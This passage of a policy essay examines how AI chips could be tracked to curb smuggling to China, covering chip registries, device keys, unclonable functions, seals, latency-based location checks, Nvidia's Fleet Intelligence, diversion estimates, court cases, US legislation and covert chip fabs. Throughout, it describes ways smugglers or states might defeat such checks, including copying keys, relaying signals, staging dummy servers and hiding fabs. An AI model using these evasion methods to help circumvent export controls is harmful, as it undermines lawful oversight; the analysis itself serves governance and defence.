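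A registry would also help second-hand buyers. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone with two suspect H100 cards asks whether they are counterfeit or refurbished. The answer is to run attestation, which can show that the chip is genuine but not that the seller had a right to sell it. A buyer who could look up the chip's key in a registry could check both.

A case from October 2026 shows how officials might use a chip registry. The security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring tools that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the tools showed each chip's unique identifier. Lava warned that the operators could have been elsewhere and routed their traffic through China, and that the finding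 did not prove a violation. With a registry, officials could have looked up the 32 identifiers and asked the last registered owner to produce the chips.

### Telling one chip from another

The registry is useful only if inspectors can match an entry to a physical chip. They have four main ways to do this.

| Method | What an inspector checks | Does it work when the chip is off? | How a cheat might defeat it |
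|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A label, or a number that software reads from the chip | Only the label | Copy the label, or make the server report a false number |
| Device key | A signature on a new random number | No | Extract the key, or keep a copy at the factory |
| Physical unclonable function (PUF) | A response that depends on random differences in the silicon | No | Read the response with a probe, or train a program to predict it |
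| Photographed seal | A random pattern, such as glitter in varnish | Yes | Lift the seal intact, get in another way, or replace the stored photograph |

Serial numbers are enough for honest bookkeeping, but not for catching smugglers. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that American prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees over servers that went to China. The prosecutors allege that the smugglers used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, and showed inspectors dummy servers. An inspector who had each server sign a random number with its secret key would have detected the dummies, unless the smugglers had also copied the keys.

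*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) lists ion beams and laser microscopes as possible tools for extracting a key from a chip. An attacker doesn't always need such expensive equipment. In October 2025, an academic project called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping their memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It did not extract keys from Nvidia's GPUs.

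Bellemare recommends deriving device keys from a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF). One common type uses memory cells that each settle at 0 or 1 when the chip powers up. Tiny mismatches between transistors decide which way most cells settle, so the pattern across a few thousand cells is different for every chip. A few cells settle differently from one start to the next, so the chip stores correction data that lets it recover the same number each time. It can use this number as its device key without storing the key while the power is off.

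This type of PUF can be cloned, despite the name "physical unclonable function". The key exists in the circuits while the chip is using it, and in 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues cloned such a PUF by reading out one chip and altering another with an ion beam. Some other PUFs give a different response to each question, and an attacker who collects enough responses may be able to train a program to predict the rest. Researchers at MIT have deliberately given chips a shared fingerprint so that they can recognise each other, according to All About Industries' *A Shared Digital Fingerprint for Enhanced Chip Security Right from Manufacturing*. Their purpose was legitimate, but a state that controls a fab might try something similar to make AI chips with duplicate fingerprints.

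Photographed seals are cruder but need no electronics, so they would still work on a chip that was in storage or broken. A technician brushes glitter varnish over a screw or the edge of a lid and photographs it. The flakes settle at random, so someone who breaks the seal can't easily make another with the same pattern. American weapons laboratories developed a similar tag for arms control, using reflective crystals in clear resin. Such a seal identifies the box or package it is on, not the die inside, so inspectors would have to apply it under supervision soon after final test.

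### Fingerprinting the Nvidia H200

Most AI chips now in use have no PUF that outsiders can query, but software may still be able to fingerprint them. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an IEEE Spectrum article, mentions an experiment that produced unique identifiers for Nvidia's H200. The experiment matches work by Wayne Tee of the fellowship programme Pivotal Research and Jonathan Happel of the company TamperSec.

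Tee and Happel fingerprint a chip by making its processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the order. Small physical differences between the units affect which gets there first, and the results of many races form the fingerprint. A seed number from the regulator sets random delays before each race, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint and a cheat can't just replay an old one.

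They tested this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each seed. They used eight of the ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched a single run correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they made no mistakes.

That is impressive for software that needs no new hardware, but 24 chips is a small sample. The lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the better result is 98.5 per cent. An error rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 1,500 false alarms if a regulator checked 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

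Registration could also take a long time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, and the regulator should use each seed only once. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds, and recording eight runs for each would occupy a new chip for nearly 12 hours. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours.

The length of a run is a bigger problem when the regulator also wants to know where the chip is. A cheat who ran the program just 1 per cent faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, would save 29 milliseconds. In that time a message can travel 2,900 kilometres by fibre and back, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Guangzhou. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk, and suggest repeatedly trying to break the method and keeping a stock of different fingerprinting programs that cheats have not seen.

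*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses a coarser fingerprint, the small rounding errors in a GPU's calculations. These errors are the same for all chips of the same model, so they could expose an ordinary computer being passed off as an H200, but not one H200 swapped for another.

### How a quick reply limits the distance

A regulator locates a chip by timing the chip's signed replies to a trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the server's message had at most 5 milliseconds to reach the chip. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds through air or a vacuum, and about 1,000 kilometres through fibre. The chip is therefore probably within 1,000 kilometres of the server and certainly within 1,500, provided the key that signs the replies is still inside it.

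The larger figure is safer to use against a state, which could build a radio link faster than fibre. The regulator also shouldn't subtract the time the chip normally needs to sign, because a cheat might sign faster.

Whether 1,500 kilometres is precise enough depends on how far the server is from the places being ruled out. Hainan and the Chinese mainland are more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules both out. Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the mainland, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule out the mainland.

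With several landmark servers, the regulator can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. An owner can make the circles bigger by delaying the replies, but can't make the chip seem closer to a server than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that manipulation would leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. Busy networks also cause delays, so the regulator should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

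A copied key defeats all this, because a computer near the landmark server can use it to answer for a chip in another country. A relay without the key is much less useful, since it has to forward the random number to the chip and wait for the signature. It can still fool a regulator who relies on internet addresses, or who assumes signals travel at fibre speed when the relay has a faster link. A smuggler who controls the landmark server, or the clock that times the replies, doesn't need the key to be nearby.

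### Trials and Nvidia's software

Internet cables do not run in straight lines, so measured accuracy is worse than the clock alone would allow. Kohls and Diaz tested a delay-based method on a public network in 2022 and found a median error of less than 100 kilometres. According to El Español, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks such a system could hardly do better than about 20 kilometres even under the best conditions. An error of 20 kilometres corresponds to 0.2 milliseconds of round-trip time by fibre. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

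Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, according to sources who spoke to Reuters. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that location verification has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. The start-up Lucid Computing is developing certificates that combine a chip's identity and location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

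CSET compared timed replies with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and guessing location from network connections. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said that only physical inspections and timed replies proved verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. But Feldgoise said that timed replies have serious limitations, and recommended supplementing them with inspections.

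In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their GPUs. According to The American Bazaar, the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official said only that its accuracy would be similar to that of other internet-based services. Nvidia named the software Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available for free in May 2026.

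In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional, if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November the company said it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

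The software still falls well short of a registry. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. Nvidia has also disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

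Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For a Hopper chip, the software therefore can't provide the signed proof that a suspicious regulator would want. The owner also installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it out, and this would raise an alarm only if someone expected reports from the chip.

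### Chips that send no signal

A chip can't respond to a landmark server while it is in a crate, and a great many chips can be in storage at once. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warns that checks on installed chips reveal little about shipping and warehousing.

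Older methods have to cover this part of the journey. Some companies send staff to follow a production run and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a tracker follows the crate, so smugglers can evade it by repacking the chips. Customs officers can also open crates. In October 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found that 30 servers with AI chips had been declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. A registry would let officers check serial numbers against the declared route on the spot.

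Installed chips also go offline, because of power cuts, network faults, maintenance or an owner with something to hide, and a landmark server cannot distinguish between these causes. If 1 per cent of 100,000 registered chips are offline on an ordinary day, a smuggler could remove several hundred without making the total look unusual. The regulator should therefore track how long each chip has been offline, not just how many are offline. After perhaps two weeks, the owner would have to reconnect the chip or show it to an inspector.

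Random physical counts would catch owners who ignored this rule or had copied their chips' keys. If an owner has moved 5,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who ask to see 59 at random have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing. The formula is the same as for taking chips apart, but these inspections leave the chips intact. Inspectors would compare each chip's seal with its photograph and have the chip sign a random number on a computer they had brought. The owner should have only hours to produce each chip, because within days a missing one could be brought back from somewhere else.

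Inspections need to be a surprise. A bill before the US Congress would accept "periodic" audits as one way to secure exported chips, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could prepare for visits at regular intervals. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The choice of inspector also matters. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an interest in further sales, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Under an agreement, inspectors could work in randomly chosen pairs, with each member from a different employer.

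Cameras can cover the time between visits. They are good for detecting the removal of large servers, some of which weigh more than a tonne, but they could miss a single chip carried out in a bag. Seals on the server lids would show which machines had been opened, and the recordings could then show who opened them. Live video is less reliable than a visit because the owner can stage what it shows. An inspector can make staging harder by choosing a rack during the call and asking to see a particular server opened.

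### Confirming that a chip is gone

Owners could easily excuse a missing chip by saying they threw it away. Scher and colleagues would require certified destruction, which would make the owner responsible for proving that the chip was destroyed.

A shredder can easily break a chip's die and memory into useless pieces, but an inspector first has to confirm that it is the right chip. A working chip can prove its identity by signing a random number just before it is shredded. If the chip is dead, the inspector would have to rely on the photographed seal or open the package and look for identifying marks on the die, since an owner might attach the chip's label to a worthless part and keep the real chip. If neither check confirmed the chip's identity, it should stay in sealed storage and on the owner's account.

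AI companies replace their chips after a few years, but an old chip may still be valuable to a smaller company or to a state that can't buy new ones. The registry would have to follow each chip through any resale until an inspector saw it destroyed, even if the first owner had gone out of business. The chip's public key should stay on the list after that, because a later message signed with the matching private key would mean that either the chip survived or someone copied the key. The regulator would then have to reopen the case.

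## How many chips are being diverted now, and what do existing laws do about it?

No government keeps a registry like this yet, so researchers have to use indictments, news reports and the grey market where Chinese dealers sell the chips to estimate how many AI chips have reached China in breach of American rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and enough for six of the 100,000-chip training runs that Scher and Thiergart worry about.

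### Why the range is so wide

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip diversion. The first added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that total: the Supermicro case, which is now before an American court, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in storage or in a building that nobody checked.

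The researchers discount these cases because prosecutors have proved few of them in court, then divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Nobody knows this share, and the uncertainty about it accounts for most of the range in the final estimate. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, partly because about that much tax evasion comes to light, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If the known cases amount to 130,000 H100-equivalents after this discount, the total is about 160,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, but 1.3 million if only 10 per cent does.

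The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Some dealers sold a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumes sales of between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year per dealer, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers.

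The first method gives a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the second gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than either, because Epoch AI averages simulated results from the two methods, so a low result from one is usually offset by a higher one from the other. This assumes the methods have independent errors, but both draw on some of the same cases, so the combined lower limit looks too high.

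Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates only weakly confirm each other because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

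Trade records provide more independent evidence. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods travelling through a third country. Some of these servers may also be in the cases that Epoch AI had already counted, so the two figures can't be added together.

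A few of the chips appear in Chinese government records. C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The sellers bundled them into much larger contracts.

### What the court cases show

Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the US Department of Justice. Over about seven months, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI infers from the plea agreement that 1,776 chips reached China.

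Prosecutors charged two other men over the same network. Prosecutors allege that the network replaced the Nvidia labels at its American warehouses with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts, and one of the two men allegedly helped stage sham inspections, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

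If the chips were relabeled before they left the United States, the export notifications that CNAS proposes would have missed them, because nobody declared an export of AI chips. A registry that also covered domestic sales would still have listed the chips under their last registered buyer, and officials could have asked that buyer to show them the chips.

The Supermicro case is much larger, but prosecutors have only brought charges so far. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, using false documents that named it as the end user. Prosecutors say the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on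 to the buyer, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly took this route within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The accused allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and later reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and another man preparing the dummies. The prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first made them suspicious.

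In 2025, Gregory Allen, a Washington policy analyst, told a House committee about a December 2024 news investigation. It found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection.

Signed replies would have exposed the dummies, but asking the buyer before the sale where it would power the servers might have stopped the scheme much earlier. The indictment alleges that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 chips. At 700 to 1,200 watts each, the chips alone would draw 56 to 96 megawatts. A genuine buyer should be able to show a contract for that much power.

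In a third case, ordinary customer checks seem to have worked. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) describes an attempt to send chips to China through Thailand. Three men also face charges in this case but have not been convicted. In October 2023, one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, signed a certificate that they were not for China, and paid more than $20 million in advance.

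He then asked the seller to copy his two partners into an email about the compliance review. The seller replied that one partner's company was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker could not verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through. A few months later the same man tried and failed to order 500 servers for a second Thai company. A shared list of refused buyers and their agents would help other sellers recognise such customers.

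These buyers were careless, and the seller's staff wanted to know the truth. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse the seller's own executives of helping the buyer pass customer checks. Such checks offer little protection when the seller's executives help the buyer.

Another indictment, from autumn 2026, shows how accurate shipping records can still mislead people about where servers end up. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, a Californian businessman, of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a packing list recorded the shipment of 27 servers from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. A registry that expected a first signed reply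 from a data centre in Malaysia would have raised an alarm when none came.

Punishments can be light compared with the profits. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One of the men in the Thai case allegedly wrote to a partner about making millions of dollars per order. But the main charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison.

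### What Nvidia's chief executive now accepts

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies.

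Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He said the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang didn't estimate how many chips have been diverted, so his testimony does not narrow Epoch AI's range. If Nvidia can't track its chips past its customers' customers, that is a good argument for a registry that every later owner has to update.

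### The law in December 2026

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on China | In force | Licences for advanced AI chips, with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
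| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the annual defence bill, but not yet law | A way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the same bill, but not yet law | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate in May 2026 and sent to the House | Rewards for people who report illegal exports |

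The controls on China allow some chip sales. President Trump has allowed sales of the H200 and said that 25 per cent would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A House committee revealed that his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked Chinese companies for comments on the proposed licence conditions and passed them to the government. The number of chips approved is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, which is 466,000 when measured in chips rather than computing power. But the approved chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since said that it has stopped selling licensed H200s.

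The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule responds to routes like those in the court cases, such as Lui's alleged use of Malaysia and Singapore when neither required a licence. Officials can now investigate buyers in the five countries before the chips leave. Smugglers may switch to other countries, but the commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

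BIS has few people to check on foreign buyers. In 2023 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, but trackers are better suited to gathering evidence about a few suspects than to monitoring every shipment. In the Supermicro case, a tracker inside a server could have revealed the alleged route to China.

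### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), the last lawmaker whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

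The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Rehman points out that location signals are one of several options, and that Commerce decides which to require. The text limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, so the department could not use this provision to demand a new kind of chip.

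Companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* explains that Commerce could accept a company's existing security practices as a mechanism and could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. The committee's version of the bill does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch.

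The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has also argued that off-switches would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. This is a serious objection to off-switches, but it applies much less to software that only reports a chip's location.

It has become harder to argue that chip tracking isn't feasible. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what it requires. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies abroad to use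 its own location software.

On cost, the sponsors say that the bill is flexible, that companies can build on what they already do, and that the software is cheap compared with the chips. On effectiveness, Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, argues that some companies claim not to have known about smuggling while diversion remains unsolved. That is a good reason to try something new, but not evidence that any particular mechanism would work.

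A weak choice by Commerce could change little. If it accepted periodic audits that relied on labels and serial numbers, smugglers could try to pass them with dummy servers, as they allegedly did in 2025. Even a stronger choice would do little about chips that smugglers had already brought into China.

### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act relies on whistleblowers instead of technology. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that someone whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawfully reporting violations. The bill is not one of the three that lawmakers have cleared for the defence package, and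 it will lapse unless the House passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Large smuggling schemes need many helpers, such as the people who repack servers and change labels, and any of them could become a witness. A $100 million fine would earn an informant between $10 million and $30 million. But the reward depends on how much the government collects, so an employee of a rich American manufacturer could expect a large payment, while a warehouse worker who exposed an empty shell company might get nothing.

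### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country, such as Malaysia, over the internet. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimates because they were generally permitted. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

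The November rule restricts large rentals. It requires a licence if a company knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

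Smaller rentals can still be lawful. Data centres count together only if they share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company could apparently lawfully rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres and run separate jobs on them. If it split one training run across the sites, they would count together, but officials would need to know what the chips were doing to prove that it had done so.

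The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale describes it as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, and notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that relied on the earlier guidance have good reason to dispute that.

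Most checks designed for smuggling cannot detect a forbidden rental, because the chips stay in the declared building with their seals intact and reply promptly and correctly to the landmark server. Officials have to find out who the customer is, and a Chinese company can hide behind a foreign subsidiary or a reseller, much as smugglers hide behind shell companies. The rule therefore expects exporters to keep records of how data centres vet their customers. An international agreement would need similar records, or monitors that show what work the chips are doing, because counting the chips in Malaysia would not reveal that a company in China was using them.

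## Could a state make or keep AI chips outside the system?

A chip registry can only track the chips entered in it. A state could avoid it by making chips in secret or by hiding chips it already owned when an agreement began. Baker describes three ways to make chips in secret: a declared plant can under-report its output, it can run undeclared machines in a secret room, or the state can build an undeclared plant. Inspectors at a declared plant can look for signs of the first two. To find an undeclared plant, governments would need satellite images, suppliers' sales records or informants.

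### What a hidden fab would need

| Need | What might reveal it | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | The makers' delivery and service records | Buy used machines through intermediaries, or build its own |
| Spare parts | Orders that do not match the declared machines | Strip old machines, or take parts from a declared fab |
| Chemicals, gases and blank wafers | Sales to an unfamiliar customer | Order too much for a declared fab and pass on the rest |
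| Power and cooling | A large, constant load and the equipment to supply it | Build next to a factory that uses as much |
| Skilled staff | Engineers who disappear from their old jobs, or who talk | False names, isolated teams, threats |
| HBM | Stacks missing from the memory makers' counts | Stockpile it early, or use ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | Deliveries of specialised machines | Use spare hours at a declared plant |

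Power and chemicals are weak clues because many legitimate factories use a lot of both. Machines, memory and staff are better clues because they are scarce. Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. But a state that already has a chip industry would only have to hide one plant, which it could supply from its declared ones.

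### Making AI chips without EUV machines

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. SMIC instead prints the finest layers in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Each pass has to line up with the others, so more dies fail. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Huawei Ascend chips, as Tom's Hardware reports, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

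Chinese AI chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic circuits. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic before 2030.

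Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, so Huawei would need a busier second half to reach 1.5 million.

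Memory is currently a tighter limit than lithography. Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half the chips probably use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun sending samples of a newer type of HBM, but only 20 to 30 per cent of it works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

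### How small could a hidden fab be?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too complex and large to build in secret. China's known plants provide a way to test this.

To make the equivalent of 100,000 H100s within a year, a state would need 200,000 chips like the Ascend 950, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. By the formula used earlier for the H100, a wafer has room for about 143 such dies, of which 57 would work at a yield of 40 per cent. If a quarter of the chips then failed in packaging, the state would need about 9,300 wafers, or fewer than 800 a month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. The hidden fab would need just over 1 per cent of that capacity.

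The fab might not need many lithography machines either. If a DUV machine prints 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, and each wafer passes through it 60 times, one machine can handle 2,000 wafers a month. But the fab would also need at least one of every other kind of machine, and if it had only one of some kind, production would stop whenever that machine broke down.

Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore right about frontier chips, since even China's openly known fabs can't make chips that match Nvidia's latest. But an agreement would limit total computing power, which a larger number of weaker chips can also supply. Their point about complexity is stronger than their point about size. SMIC gets poor yields despite having experienced staff and foreign machines, and a secret plant would probably do worse. A state starting from nothing has little chance of building one. China is a harder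 case, because it could move machines and engineers from its existing fabs.

Running the extra wafers at a known plant would be simpler still. Outsiders know too little about Chinese production to notice 800 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Two months later, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put the whole country's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month. The difference between capacity and output may explain some of the gap, but the gap is about 30 times the size of the hidden run. Only inspectors inside the fabs could find such a small discrepancy.

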